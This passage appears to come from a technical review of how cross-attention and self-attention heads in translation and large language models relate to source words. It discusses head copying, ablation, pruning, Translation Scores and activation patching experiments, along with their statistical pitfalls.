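A narrow bootstrap interval applies only to the trained model that was tested. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) computed profiles of how models' heads attend. A model's profiles from two halves of the documents agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99, but agreement between models of different architectures was 0.37. More test sentences would have made the 0.99 more secure without helping to establish how well different architectures agree.

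Retraining the same architecture also changes its heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-like language models up to 50 times from different random seeds. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run, by the cosine similarity of their attention maps. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Early and late layers were consistently more stable than middle ones. This is mildly encouraging for a claim about last-layer heads, though these models have no cross-attention.

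A repeat of the translation test could match heads across runs by how often they pick the same source word on a fixed set of translations. Taking the best of eight possible matches inflates the agreement, so the shuffled picks need the same matching. The average over all heads needs no matching. In a hypothetical example where five runs beat a control by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, the 95% interval is still wide, at roughly 0.4 to 1.6.

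#### Many heads at once

A six-layer decoder with eight heads per layer has 48 heads. Testing each against four controls takes 192 tests, and at the usual 5% level, about ten would succeed even if no head were better than any control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this problem in a version of BERT with random weights. Without a correction for the number of tests, many components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive.

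Whether testing several heads requires a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. The claim that at least one head aligns to likely next words needs a correction, because each extra head is another chance to find support by luck. A good method is to shuffle the picks many times, record the best score of any head in each shuffle, and compare the real best score with those. The claim that every head aligns gets harder to support with each extra head, so it needs no correction if each of the eight last-layer heads must pass its own test at the 5% level, and one clear failure refutes it.

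Choosing a measure and cut-off also counts as searching. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested whether four heads that mattered in one task also ranked highly on a measure of text copying. With the measure and cut-off fixed, the probability of such a match by chance was 0.0013. When the shuffles accounted for choosing among three measures and three cut-offs, the probability rose to 0.0133, though the finding survived.

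With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Twenty shuffles are enough for a single test at the 5% level, but dividing that level among 192 tests requires at least 3,839.

A head may fail to beat a control significantly because the test used too few sentences. To refute the claim, a researcher needs to decide in advance what advantage would be too small to matter. A reasonable limit is 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the word's probability. If the whole interval for a head's advantage over the untranslated-word control lies below 0.69, the head doesn't align to the next word in any useful sense. If the interval includes 0.69, the test is inconclusive.

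## Changing a head's attention to see whether the translation changes

A low NLL shows that a head's attention and the model's next-word probabilities are associated, but not that one affects the other. If a head's block of the output matrix contained only zeros, the head would add nothing to the layer's output wherever it attended, yet its candidate words could still have excellent ranks and NLLs. Only changing the head's attention while the model runs would show that it has no effect.

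### Copying one head's weights to the others

The best-known intervention of this kind is Sun and colleagues' "he said:" example. The Chinese sentence is about a fall in exports that has hurt India's economy since the previous September. After "he said:", Sun and colleagues copied the weights of head 4, 5 or 6 to the other seven heads and let the model continue:

| Head copied | Picked source word | The translation continues |
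|---|---|---|
| 4 | 以来 (since) | "since september last year, the decline in exports…" |
| 5 | 下降 (decline) | "the decline in exports has led to…" |
| 6 | 出口 (exports) | "exports have declined since september last year…" |

All three are reasonable translations. With heads 4 and 6, the candidate word comes next, but with head 5, "the" comes before it. The rest of the sentence changes to fit the new beginning.

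Sun and colleagues conclude that choosing a head gives precise control over the next word. But this example is a single sentence, and they don't report how often copying produces the candidate word in general. They also don't show what the model writes here without intervention, and that output may be one of the three continuations.

The effect of copying on the layer is easy to write down. Let fₕⱼ be the vector that head h would contribute if all its weight were on source position j. The layer's normal output is the sum of aₕⱼfₕⱼ over all heads and positions. When every head has the weights of head s, the output becomes

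c′ = Σₕ Σⱼ aₛⱼ fₕⱼ = Σⱼ aₛⱼ (Σₕ fₕⱼ)

Each head keeps its own value matrix, so the heads still extract different information from the encoder's vectors, but they now all extract it from the same positions. If head 6 has nearly all its weight on 出口, the layer adds what all eight heads extract from that position and almost nothing from the rest of the sentence.

### Sampling heads to vary the translation

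Sun and colleagues turned copying into a method for producing several different translations of a sentence. They found that copying a random head at every step badly damaged the translations, so they restricted it to steps where the heads disagree. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Count how many of the eight heads pick each source word.
2. If no word has more than K heads, draw one head at random and copy its weights to the other seven.
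3. Otherwise, leave the step unchanged.

A word that three heads pick is three times as likely to be drawn as a word that only one head picks. Setting K to 0 gives the ordinary model, and setting it to 8 means copying at every step. Sun and colleagues ran the method five times per sentence and kept the most probable translation from each run.

The rule treats end tokens like any other token. In the "Gestern fielen die Preise." example, heads A to D all pick different positions, so any K above 0 leads to copying. Drawing head A or B should produce a good opening, "yesterday" or "prices". Drawing head D gives every head a weight of 0.70 on the end symbol. If the value vectors there are near zero, the layer contributes very little from the source sentence. In a multilingual model such as NLLB-200, the rule might hardly ever lead to copying at small K, because the end symbol attracts most of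 the cross-attention and the method leaves a step unchanged when more than K heads pick that symbol. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* points out that tokens of this kind are present at every step.

#### Quality and variety

Sun and colleagues used BLEU in two ways. Reference BLEU is the usual comparison with human translations, where higher is better. Pairwise BLEU compares the model's five translations of a sentence with each other. It is 100 when they are identical, and lower values mean more variety. These are the Chinese–English averages over three test sets:

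| Method | Reference BLEU | Pairwise BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (baseline) | 44.32 | 83.95 |
| Copying, K = 3 | 42.66 | 66.18 |
| Copying, K = 4 | 39.80 | 51.66 |
| Copying, K = 5 | 37.57 | 43.74 |
| Copying, K = 8 | 35.20 | 37.82 |
| Drawing each word from the model's probabilities | 20.62 | 10.72 |

The baseline's pairwise BLEU is for five candidates from a single beam search, which differ in a few words. Five separate runs without copying would have produced identical translations and scored 100. Copying at K = 3 therefore lowers pairwise BLEU from 100 to 66.18. The reference BLEU of 44.32 needs no adjustment because it is the score of the baseline's top translation, which all five runs would have produced.

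At K = 8, the model keeps about 79% of its reference BLEU even though all eight heads take their weights from a randomly drawn head at every step. If the heads usually attended to words that couldn't sensibly come next, we would expect much worse translations, at least in a two-layer decoder that relies heavily on its last layer.

The effect also appeared in two language pairs without Chinese. At K = 8, pairwise BLEU was 38.36 for English–German, and reference BLEU fell from 26.31 to 19.76. For English–Romanian, pairwise BLEU was 50.56, and reference BLEU fell from 31.76 to 26.43. The effect was much smaller at K = 3, with pairwise BLEU at 78.96 for English–German and 82.41 for English–Romanian.

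#### The noise control

Any random disturbance makes translations more varied, so Sun and colleagues compared their method with noise. In each of the baseline's translations, they replaced a word with an unknown-word symbol with probability p, and swapped two words with the same probability. Raising p lowers both pairwise and reference BLEU. On one of the test sets, copying had a much higher reference BLEU than noise at the same pairwise BLEU.

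This rules out the possibility that the varied translations are merely damaged. But the noise is added to finished text, so the model cannot recover from it. After a disturbance inside the decoder, the model can still build a fluent sentence around whatever word comes out. A fair comparison would disturb the attention weights in another way.

Wu, Feng and Shao (2020) come closer to this in *Generating Diverse Translation from Model Distribution with Dropout*. They varied the translations of a six-layer Chinese–English model by randomly switching off units throughout the network, with a separately trained probability for each unit. One setting scored 41.69 BLEU and 58.99 pairwise BLEU, compared with 42.20 and 60.29 for Sun and colleagues' six-layer model at K = 8. The test sets overlap only partly, so the comparison is approximate, but random dropping produced about as much variety at about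 the same quality without using source words. Varied, good translations are therefore weak evidence that heads align to particular words. The "he said:" example is better evidence because the continuation matches the word the copied head picked.

### Copying in deeper decoders

The scores above come from the two-layer decoder. Sun and colleagues repeated the Chinese–English sampling at the other decoder depths they tried. The table shows their results for K = 8 and the loss in reference BLEU, calculated from their figures.

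| Decoder layers | Reference BLEU, baseline | Reference BLEU, K = 8 | Loss | Pairwise BLEU, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.71 | 26.32 | 16.39 | 27.53 |
| 2 | 44.32 | 35.20 | 9.12 | 37.82 |
| 3 | 44.50 | 39.72 | 4.78 | 48.08 |
| 4 | 44.19 | 40.85 | 3.34 | 53.50 |
| 6 | 44.06 | 42.20 | 1.86 | 60.29 |
| 8 | 43.50 | 42.41 | 1.09 | 64.26 |
| 12 | 43.66 | 43.13 | 0.53 | 70.40 |

Changing attention affects the translation less with each additional layer. In a twelve-layer decoder, the same depth as in NLLB-200 and mBART-50, giving all eight heads the same weights at every step lowers the BLEU score by only half a point.

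Sun and colleagues' algorithm doesn't specify which layer the copying happens in. Their claim is about the last layer, and the results fit copying only in that layer, since a deeper decoder has more cross-attention layers that the method would leave unchanged. Copying in every layer would probably do at least as much damage in deep models as in shallow ones.

The trend may arise because the last layer has less influence in a deep decoder, where the layers below have already done most of the processing, or because its heads agree more often, so that copying changes less. The results for smaller K favour the first explanation. If we measure the effect as the fall in pairwise BLEU from 100, copying at K = 3 produces 54% of the K = 8 effect with two layers and 80% with twelve. At K = 3, the method acts only at steps where the heads are well spread out, so the twelve-layer model must have plenty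 of such steps. However, pairwise BLEU isn't a linear scale, and some of the spread may be over words that matter little.

The six-layer result is the relevant one for ordinary translation models. Its pairwise BLEU of 60.29 shows that the last layer's attention still affects the wording. It doesn't show how many steps are affected, since one changed word early in a sentence can change everything after it. Measuring the effect at each step requires keeping the previously translated words fixed and looking only at the next word.

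### What copying leaves untested

Subtracting the layer's normal output from its output after copying gives

c′ − c = Σₕ Σⱼ (aₛⱼ − aₕⱼ) fₕⱼ

For the copied head, where h = s, every term is zero. Copying head 6's weights to the other seven heads doesn't change what head 6 does, so the whole change comes from those seven. The experiment therefore shows that a source word can steer the output when all the heads attend to it, but not how much head 6 contributed to the output before the copying.

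In the "Gestern" example, "yesterday" has a probability of 0.46 and "prices" 0.30, so the score for "yesterday" is higher by ln(0.46/0.30), or 0.43. Suppose that each head raises the score of a word's translation by 0.15 when it points at that word. If only head A moves from "Gestern" to "Preise", the gap shrinks by 0.30 and "yesterday" stays ahead. If heads A, C and D all take head B's weights, the gap shrinks by 0.60 and "prices" becomes more likely. Copying head B's weights to the other heads would therefore change the next word, although moving any single head would not.

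#### The missing random source word

Sun and colleagues never made all the heads attend to a source word that none of them had focused on. Without that control, we can't tell whether attending to 出口 changes the translation because the word was already a candidate for translation at that step or because the model translates any word that all its heads attend to.

A good version of the control would take the drawn head's weights, swap the largest with that of a random source word, and copy the result to every head. The attention would then be exactly as concentrated as in the original experiment. The random word should be one that the model hasn't translated yet, since a word such as 说 ("said") would make an unfairly weak comparison just after "he said:". The researcher would count how often an accepted translation of the forced word comes next, and measure how far the translations' BLEU against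 the reference falls.

If random words steer the model as well as the picked words do, with no greater loss of quality, copying does not support the idea that heads select likely next words, though it would still show that attention in this layer affects the output. If random words usually either fail to appear in the translation or spoil it, the result at K = 8 becomes much better evidence for that idea.

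The closest existing experiment, in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019), used a recurrent translation model with a single set of attention weights. When the weights were shuffled so that a different source word had the largest, the model produced the same content word 6% of the time, compared with 83% when it attended only to the original top source word. The experiment measured how often the original output word was kept, but not whether a translation of the newly attended word replaced it.

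The experiment can also run in reverse, starting from a target word and looking for the attention that would produce it. Zenkel and colleagues did this to extract word alignments, using gradient descent to adjust attention weights to make a given word more likely. They applied it to an extra component that predicts the next word only from what it attends to in the encoder. Attention must therefore affect that component's prediction, whereas a normal last layer also receives the decoder's own vector. The same method could be applied to a normal last layer to test whether 出口 is the source word that best promotes "exports".

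### Changing one head at a time

The closest test of single cross-attention heads concerns pronouns. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) changed one head at a time in an English–German translation model with six decoder layers of eight heads each, and in the small version of NLLB-200. The German word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. The test gives the model several translations that differ only in the pronoun and counts how often the correct one gets the highest probability.

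For each head, they set the weight on a chosen source word to a value C. With sₖ for the head's scores before the softmax, the new score of word j is

s̃ⱼ = ln[ C/(1 − C) · Σₖ≠ⱼ exp(sₖ) ]

The other scores don't change, so the other words keep their relative weights and split the remaining attention. If we force the head with 0.70 on "hat" to put 0.99 on "Hunger", the weight on "hat" falls to 0.008. Mąka and colleagues used C = 0.99 to test whether more attention helps and C = 0.01 to test whether the model depends on the existing attention.

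In the English–German translator, six cross-attention heads stood out for attending to the English pronoun when the model was about to write the German one. Four were in the fifth layer, one in the third and one in the last. When Mąka and colleagues changed these heads' attention weights, only two, both in the fifth layer, affected accuracy. Setting the more responsive head's weight to 0.99 raised accuracy from 81.46% to 84.21% on examples where the noun is in the same sentence. Changing the same head also raised accuracy by about 2.5 points in each of two versions of the model that read earlier sentences. In NLLB-200, several cross-attention heads attended to the pronoun, but changing them had little effect.

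So a head in the last layer can consistently attend to the right source word without visibly influencing the choice of translation. Ranks and NLLs can't detect such cases. But the test covers only the choice between "er", "sie" and "es", which the English "it" doesn't determine by itself. The test presupposes that the model writes a pronoun at all, and the last-layer head may have contributed to that, which is closer to what Sun and colleagues claim.

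Mąka and colleagues also forced pairs of responsive heads to 0.99 together. If one head alone adds 2 points and another adds 3, the pair should add 5 unless their effects overlap. Pairs gained less than the sum, but the shortfall was under 30% in every model and typically under 20% for English–German, so these heads were mostly complementary. The result may not hold for an average cross-attention head, because these were the most helpful heads in the models and many were self-attention heads.

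The same group (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to large language models in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They again found that the average attention a head gives to a useful word need not relate to the model's performance.

### Removing heads

Researchers have removed attention heads from translation models more often than they have redirected the heads' attention. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied a head's output by zero in a large English–French Transformer with six decoder layers and 16 heads per layer. Removing a single head usually made little difference. In the encoder, it changed BLEU significantly in only 8 of 96 cases, and in half of those the score went up.

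They then removed all the heads in a layer except the best one. For cross-attention, the result depended almost entirely on the layer. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their six-layer Chinese–English model when they removed the whole cross-attention stage from one layer at a time:

| Decoder layer | Change in BLEU with only the best head kept (Michel and colleagues) | BLEU with no cross-attention in the layer (Wu and colleagues) |
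|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.24 | 42.15 |
| 2 | +0.06 | 41.03 |
| 3 | +0.05 | 35.65 |
| 4 | −0.24 | 37.29 |
| 5 | −1.55 | 32.18 |
| 6 | −13.56 | 18.48 |

Michel and colleagues' full model scored 36.05, so keeping only the best head in the last layer lowered the score by more than a third. When they chose the head on one test set and measured the loss on another, the score fell by 18.89 points. They also gradually removed cross-attention heads from the whole decoder, starting with the least important. Translation quality collapsed once more than 60% were gone, but the model still translated reasonably well with only 20% of its self-attention heads.

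These losses are larger than in the depth results, where giving all the last-layer heads in a six-layer decoder the same weights cost only 1.86 points. Both interventions leave the layer with a single set of attention weights, but copying the weights keeps the value matrices of all eight heads in use, while Michel and colleagues kept one head in sixteen and lost what the other fifteen extract. The comparison suggests that the last layer depends much more on extracting several kinds of information than on attending to several places. Because the models, languages and numbers of heads differ, running both interventions on the same translator would be a better test. If the pattern held, heads could well attend to different candidate words, but a good translation would rarely depend on that difference.

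When removing attention causes a large loss, some of the damage comes from the unusual input that later stages receive, not from losing information about the source sentence. Xu and colleagues could skip last-layer cross-attention in a six-layer decoder with little harm to next-word predictions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model had to write whole translations, where one bad word can lead to more, and the stages after the missing one received input unlike anything in training. The choice of replacement also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that in language models, setting a component to zero and setting it to its average are changes of different sizes, and some fall outside the model's normal range.

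#### Removal with further training

A model can manage with far fewer heads if it has a chance to adjust. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied the output of every head in a trained English–Russian translator by a gate between 0 and 1. They then continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

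A larger λ closes more gates. The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed. The original model had 48 heads of each kind.

| Cross-attention heads left | All heads left | BLEU | BLEU if trained from scratch with the same heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 144 | 29.6 | – |
| 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
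| 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The model scored 0.7 points lower without three quarters of its cross-attention heads and an even larger share of its other heads. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, a version with 13 cross-attention heads scored 32.27, compared with 32.4 for the full model. Cross-attention heads generally remained longer than the other kinds, and most of those left were in the upper decoder layers. Like the removal experiments, this indicates that the source sentence matters most near the top of the decoder.

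Voita and colleagues also saw functions move between heads. As they removed encoder heads, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The decoder could have adjusted in the same way when they removed cross-attention heads. Their figures therefore show how few heads a translation model needs, but not how many of the original 48 were useful.

You et al. trained models with a single cross-attention head, in the last decoder layer. Across the languages tested, these models typically scored one to three BLEU points below the standard Transformer. For English–Romanian, they scored 30.4, compared with 33.0 for the standard Transformer. So one head in the last layer can be enough if the model is trained that way from the start. The collapse that Michel et al. observed reflects how a model trained with sixteen heads had distributed computation among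 them.

#### Redundancy and the claim about next words

Redundancy makes a null result hard to interpret. If removing a head changes nothing, the head may be idle, it may duplicate a remaining head, or another head may take over its role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) documents the last possibility in the small language model GPT-2, where known backup heads look unimportant on their own but rank near the top in importance once the main heads are removed.

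If Sun and colleagues' claim is right, some heads almost certainly duplicate each other, because their method assumes that several heads may share the same source word. If three heads point at "Preise", removing one may barely lower the probability of "prices", so a fair test has to remove all three. Evidence from speech recognition and translation also suggests that heads work in groups. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compared cross-attention with a separate measure of which parts of the input mattered to the output. Single heads correlated weakly with that measure, and averages over heads consistently correlated more strongly, at up to 0.588.

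BLEU is a poor measure for this purpose. All three continuations of "he said:" are good translations, so BLEU might barely change if an intervention switched the model from one to another. If removing a head ruins the translation, that shows the head mattered, but not that it mattered for its own candidate word.

### Measuring a head's effect on its own candidate word

If a head supports the word it points at, removing the head should lower the probability of that word more than it lowers the probabilities of the other heads' candidate words. For the "Gestern" example, an invented set of results might look like this, with each entry showing the change in the natural logarithm of a word's probability:

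| Head removed | "yesterday" | "prices" | "fell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (on "Gestern") | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| B (on "Preise") | +0.14 | −0.35 | +0.02 |
| C (on "fielen") | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.30 |
| D (on the end symbol) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The change for the head's own word, minus the average change for the other two words, is −0.52 for head A, −0.43 for B and −0.31 for C. A negative value means that the head specifically supports its own candidate word. A head with a value near zero might still matter for the translation, but not through the word it points at.

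No published experiment on encoder–decoder translators among those described here has measured this. It would need little beyond the data from the rank and likelihood test:

1. Use the model's own translations from free decoding, and hold the words so far fixed, so that a change at one step can't affect the next.
2. Replace each head's output with its average over many steps and sentences. Repeat with zero, and report both.
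3. Remove all the heads that share a picked source word together, as well as one by one.
4. Leave the head in place but exchange its largest weight with that of a random untranslated source word. If the head's attention has an effect, the translation of the new word should become more probable and the old candidate word less so.
5. Do the same with all the heads at once, which supplies the random-word control for Sun and colleagues' copying experiment.
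6. Run every step in each decoder layer, because the pronoun results put the responsive heads one layer below the last.

Head C shows why this test can't replace the ranks and NLLs. Removing the head makes "fell" less probable, so its attention has the expected effect. But the head still fails the likelihood test, because "fell" had a probability of only 0.0004 before the removal.

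## Running the tests on large language models

In a decoder-only language model, the self-attention heads that relate the translation to the source sentence also attend to the instructions, any examples in the prompt and the translation so far. The tests still work, but each needs an extra step to separate the source sentence from the other text. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 also score heads differently from Sun and colleagues.

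### The source sentence inside a longer prompt

Suppose the sequence contains an instruction, the sentence "Er hat Hunger." and the start of the translation, "He is". The weights of a head now add up to one over the whole sequence, as in this invented example:

| Part of the sequence | Weight | Share of the source weight |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.55 | – |
| Rest of the instruction | 0.12 | – |
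| Er | 0.02 | 12.5% |
| hat | 0.04 | 25% |
| Hunger | 0.09 | 56% |
| . | 0.01 | 6% |
| He is | 0.17 | – |

The head puts its largest weight on the first token, so a test over the whole sequence would not identify a source word. Within the source sentence, the largest weight is clearly on "Hunger", the correct source word when the next word of the translation is "hungry".

Real heads can be just as lopsided. *AlignAtt4LLM*, the simultaneous speech translator, runs on Google's language model Gemma 4 and uses eight heads per language pair, which its developers chose because they align well. On 78 test texts, these heads put an average of 81% of their weight on parts of the prompt outside the source sentence, 17% on the source sentence and 2% on newly drafted words.

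Some of the weight outside the source probably has very little effect. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that the first token often receives the most attention despite having little meaning, which suggests that some heads are inactive. The end tokens play a similar role in encoder–decoder translators, and the same precautions apply: recording the head's total source weight next to each pick and comparing the lengths of the contributions.

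The vectors at the source positions also differ from those of an encoder, because each position in a decoder-only model can draw only on earlier positions. The vector at "hat" can carry information about "Er" but not about "Hunger", while the vectors at the full stop and any instruction after it can carry information about the whole sentence. A head that attends to a colon just before the translation may therefore be using information from the source sentence without attending to any word in it.

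Fast software for running language models computes attention in one fused operation and never stores the weights, so the tests can't read them directly. *AlignAtt4LLM* instead saves the queries and keys and recomputes only the weights it needs. The picked source word can be found without the softmax, which doesn't change the order of the scores, but the total source weight requires the softmax's sum over the whole sequence. The recomputed weights differed from those of a reference program by up to 0.012, so the earlier procedure's margin of 0.01 for near-ties would be slightly too narrow here.

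### The Translation Score

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, looked for heads that map source tokens to target tokens in large language models. Their Translation Score is the share of aligned target tokens for which a head's largest weight falls on the correct source token:

TSₕ = (1/|T|) Σₜ 1[ argmaxⱼ aₕⱼ(t) ∈ S(t) ]

The sum runs over T, the target tokens that have a link to the source, and S(t) is the set of source tokens linked to token t. The bracket equals 1 if the head's pick is in S(t) and 0 otherwise. Suppose "He is hungry" has the links Er–He and Hunger–hungry. "Is" has no link, so it doesn't count. A head that picks "Er" for "He" and "hat" for "hungry" scores 0.5.

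Unlike the rank and NLL test, this score needs no candidate word, but it needs word alignments from outside the model, which link the source to the finished translation. In the "Gestern fielen die Preise." example, the rank and NLL test credits head A for picking "Gestern" and head B for picking "Preise". If the model outputs "yesterday", the alignment-based score credits only head A, although "prices" was the second most probable word.

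A group of heads with high Translation Scores cannot be widely spread over alternative next words. If two heads each pick the correct source word at 90% of steps, both must be right at 80% or more of steps, and at those steps they point to the same word or to pieces of it. High scores would therefore support the idea that heads align to source words, but count against Sun and colleagues' idea that different heads align to different words.

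As with cross-attention, a head may attend to the source of the word just generated rather than the source of the next word, so a repeat of the test should score heads against both.

Liu and colleagues found such heads, which they call token alignment heads, in every language model they studied. These made up only a small fraction of all heads, whereas Sun and colleagues describe every head of the last layer as aligning to a source word. Largely the same token alignment heads were active in different language pairs. Their number rose rapidly during pre-training, levelled off and eventually fell. Because a head's score can change during training, developers would need to measure it again after training the model further.

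#### A few heads against the average of all heads

Averaging attention weights over heads can hide a few heads that align well. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Salute the Classic* that the attention weights of language models are unsuitable for extracting word alignments. The example in the 2024 preprint comes from a version of Llama 2 trained to translate German into English. When the weights were averaged over 32 layers, every token of "Today, I'm going to the park." tended to attend to the same German word, "in".

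*AlignAtt4LLM* gives Translation Scores for its eight selected heads and for all the heads in the model, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Language pair | Eight selected heads | All 336 heads | Aligned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 90.40 | 68.49 | 11,209 |
| English–Chinese | 93.48 | 65.79 | 7,582 |
| English–Italian | 91.90 | 67.42 | 12,056 |

The eight heads are more than 20 points better in every pair. Choosing the best of 336 heads favours those that scored well by chance, but with thousands of tokens, chance can explain very little of such a gap. So Pang and colleagues' conclusion seems right for their average but wrong for individual heads. Even the score for all 336 heads is much better than the Llama 2 example would suggest, although the models differ and the ways of combining the heads may differ too.

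### Alignments made by language models

GPT-5-mini produced the alignments used for the *AlignAtt4LLM* scores, so some of the links are presumably wrong. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, measured how often another model makes such errors. They hid a sentence in a long text in one language and asked for the information in another. Using links from Qwen3-30B, they then gave each head a score much like the Translation Score. They called heads that scored at least 0.01 "retrieval-transition heads".

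An annotator fluent in English and Chinese checked 50 examples containing 1,644 pieces of Chinese words. About two thirds of the aligner's links were correct (a precision of 0.67), and it found 87% of the correct links (a recall of 0.87, though the main text of the paper gives 0.89). One of the most common errors was linking the model's own commentary, which should have had no link, to the hidden sentence. The aligner was much more reliable when it left a piece unlinked, and the annotator agreed with 95.3% of those decisions.

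Errors like these put a ceiling on the score. If a share p of the links is correct, a head's measured score is

m = p·s + (1 − p)·w

where s is how often the head picks the linked word when the link is correct, and w is how often it does so when the link is wrong. With p = 0.67, a perfect head that never followed a wrong link would score 67. To reach the 90.4 of the English–German heads, it would have to follow 71% of the wrong links. The GPT-5-mini alignments were therefore probably a good deal better than 67% correct, unless the heads and the aligner tend to make the same mistakes. Sentence-by-sentence translation should also contain less commentary than answers to questions about a long text.

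Comparisons between heads are more reliable than their individual scores. If wrong links affect two heads equally, the difference between their scores shrinks by the factor p, but their order stays the same. Patel and colleagues repeated their search with GPT-4.1 as the aligner. Both aligners gave the same 50 highest-scoring heads for answers in English, and 48 of the 50 were the same for Chinese. This shows that the selection doesn't depend much on which of the two aligners is used, but it doesn't rule out errors that both models make.

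The Translation Score excludes tokens that the aligner leaves unlinked, even when leaving them unlinked is correct. Most of the pieces that Patel and colleagues' aligner left unlinked were punctuation, forms of "to be" and fragments of Chinese characters. In encoder–decoder translators, attention often went to end tokens just before the model produced a function word or word ending, so a high Translation Score may partly reflect the absence of hard cases. A repeat should report the share of target tokens that had links and have a bilingual reader check a sample. The reader needs to go through every target word, as Patel and colleagues' annotator did, because checking only the proposed links would not reveal missing ones.

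### Removing heads and choosing a fair control

Liu and colleagues tested whether the heads they had identified matter by removing them. Translation quality fell sharply, while removing randomly chosen heads of other kinds had little effect. Removing the identified heads harmed translation more than other multilingual tasks, where the effects were mixed. These results are stronger evidence than a Translation Score alone that the heads matter for translation.

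The strength of a comparison with random heads depends on which heads are sampled. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, on average, more than 12% of heads in language models are inactive, so a random sample will include some whose removal changes nothing. The layers the random heads come from may matter more. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took random heads from the same layers as the heads under test in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with eight billion parameters. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over many translation prompts. Removing the ten most influential heads lowered BLEU about twice as much as removing ten random ones. The effect appeared in all eight target languages, but a twofold difference is much smaller than the contrast between a sharp decline and almost no change.

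How heads are disabled can also affect the random-head control. When Patel and colleagues disabled 50 random heads in Llama 3.1, its accuracy on school mathematics problems in four languages fell from 60.7% to 42.0%. Disabling the top 50 retrieval-transition heads reduced it to 2.5%. Patel and colleagues report setting all of a head's scores to the same very low number before the softmax, to push its weights towards zero. But a softmax gives equal scores equal weights, so if the software follows the published formula, the "disabled" heads still add a plain average over the earlier tokens. Setting each head's output to zero or to its usual average would avoid this.

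Those mathematics problems and their answers were in the same language, so heads found through cross-language alignment also mattered when there was nothing to translate. Brinton and colleagues saw a similar effect on multiple-choice questions. A large loss in BLEU is therefore not enough evidence to call a head a translation head. The control heads should come from the same layers as the tested heads and have outputs of similar size, and the model should also do a task in a single language.

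### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from a different prompt, which makes it possible to test what kind of information the head carries. It uses a clean prompt, which leads to the right answer, and a corrupted one, which is similar but lacks one piece of information:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of the right next token, y.
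3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and see how much the probability recovers.

The score is the change in the logarithm of the probability:

Δ = ln p(y | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − ln p(y | corrupted prompt)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10, Δ is ln 5, or 1.61. A head whose output is the same in both runs has a Δ of zero, however much the model relies on it, so the heads the method can find depend on the corruption used.

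#### Single words

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, used a variant called path patching, which traces a head's effect along a particular route to the output. They gave Llama 2 prompts such as "English: cloud - 中文:", where 中文 means "Chinese", and kept the ones it completed correctly. They corrupted these prompts by replacing the name of the target language with "Nothing". Unlike in the steps above, they patched outputs from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. They called a head crucial if this changed the correct token's score by more than 1%.

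Fewer than 5% of heads were crucial, most of them in layers 12 to 20 and the last two. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their crucial heads, and pairs such as Chinese–English and English–Chinese shared more than 70%. English-to-Chinese accuracy dropped steeply as Zhang and colleagues removed more of the crucial heads, but stayed within 2% when they removed random heads. The published version, *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, refines the patching method and again finds that a sparse set of components drives translation.

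Zhang and colleagues sorted the crucial heads by the tokens that dominated their outputs. Source heads concentrate on the source word, indicator heads on the language names and the colon, and positional heads on neighbouring tokens. The source heads look like alignment heads, but these prompts can't confirm it because each has only one source word to translate, so they don't test whether a head can distinguish between source words such as "Gestern" and "Preise".

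#### Whole sentences

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended activation patching to sentences, in 20 directions between English and ten other languages. Their clean prompt had five example translations followed by a new sentence, with no instruction. They corrupted the examples in two ways:

- **Language.** They replaced each translation with a correct one in some other language, so the examples no longer showed which language to write.
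- **Meaning.** They paired each source sentence with a random sentence in the right language, so the examples no longer showed that the task was translation.

Patching is possible at many tokens in a sentence. To choose one, Lasnier and colleagues fed the model a reference translation and picked the position where the model's next-word probabilities differed most between the clean and corrupted prompts. The choice mattered little for finding heads, since patching at the first token gave similar top heads.

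Only five to ten heads stood out for each corruption, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that restore the language "language heads" and those that restore the meaning "translation heads". In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the top 5% of heads on each list had a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.13.

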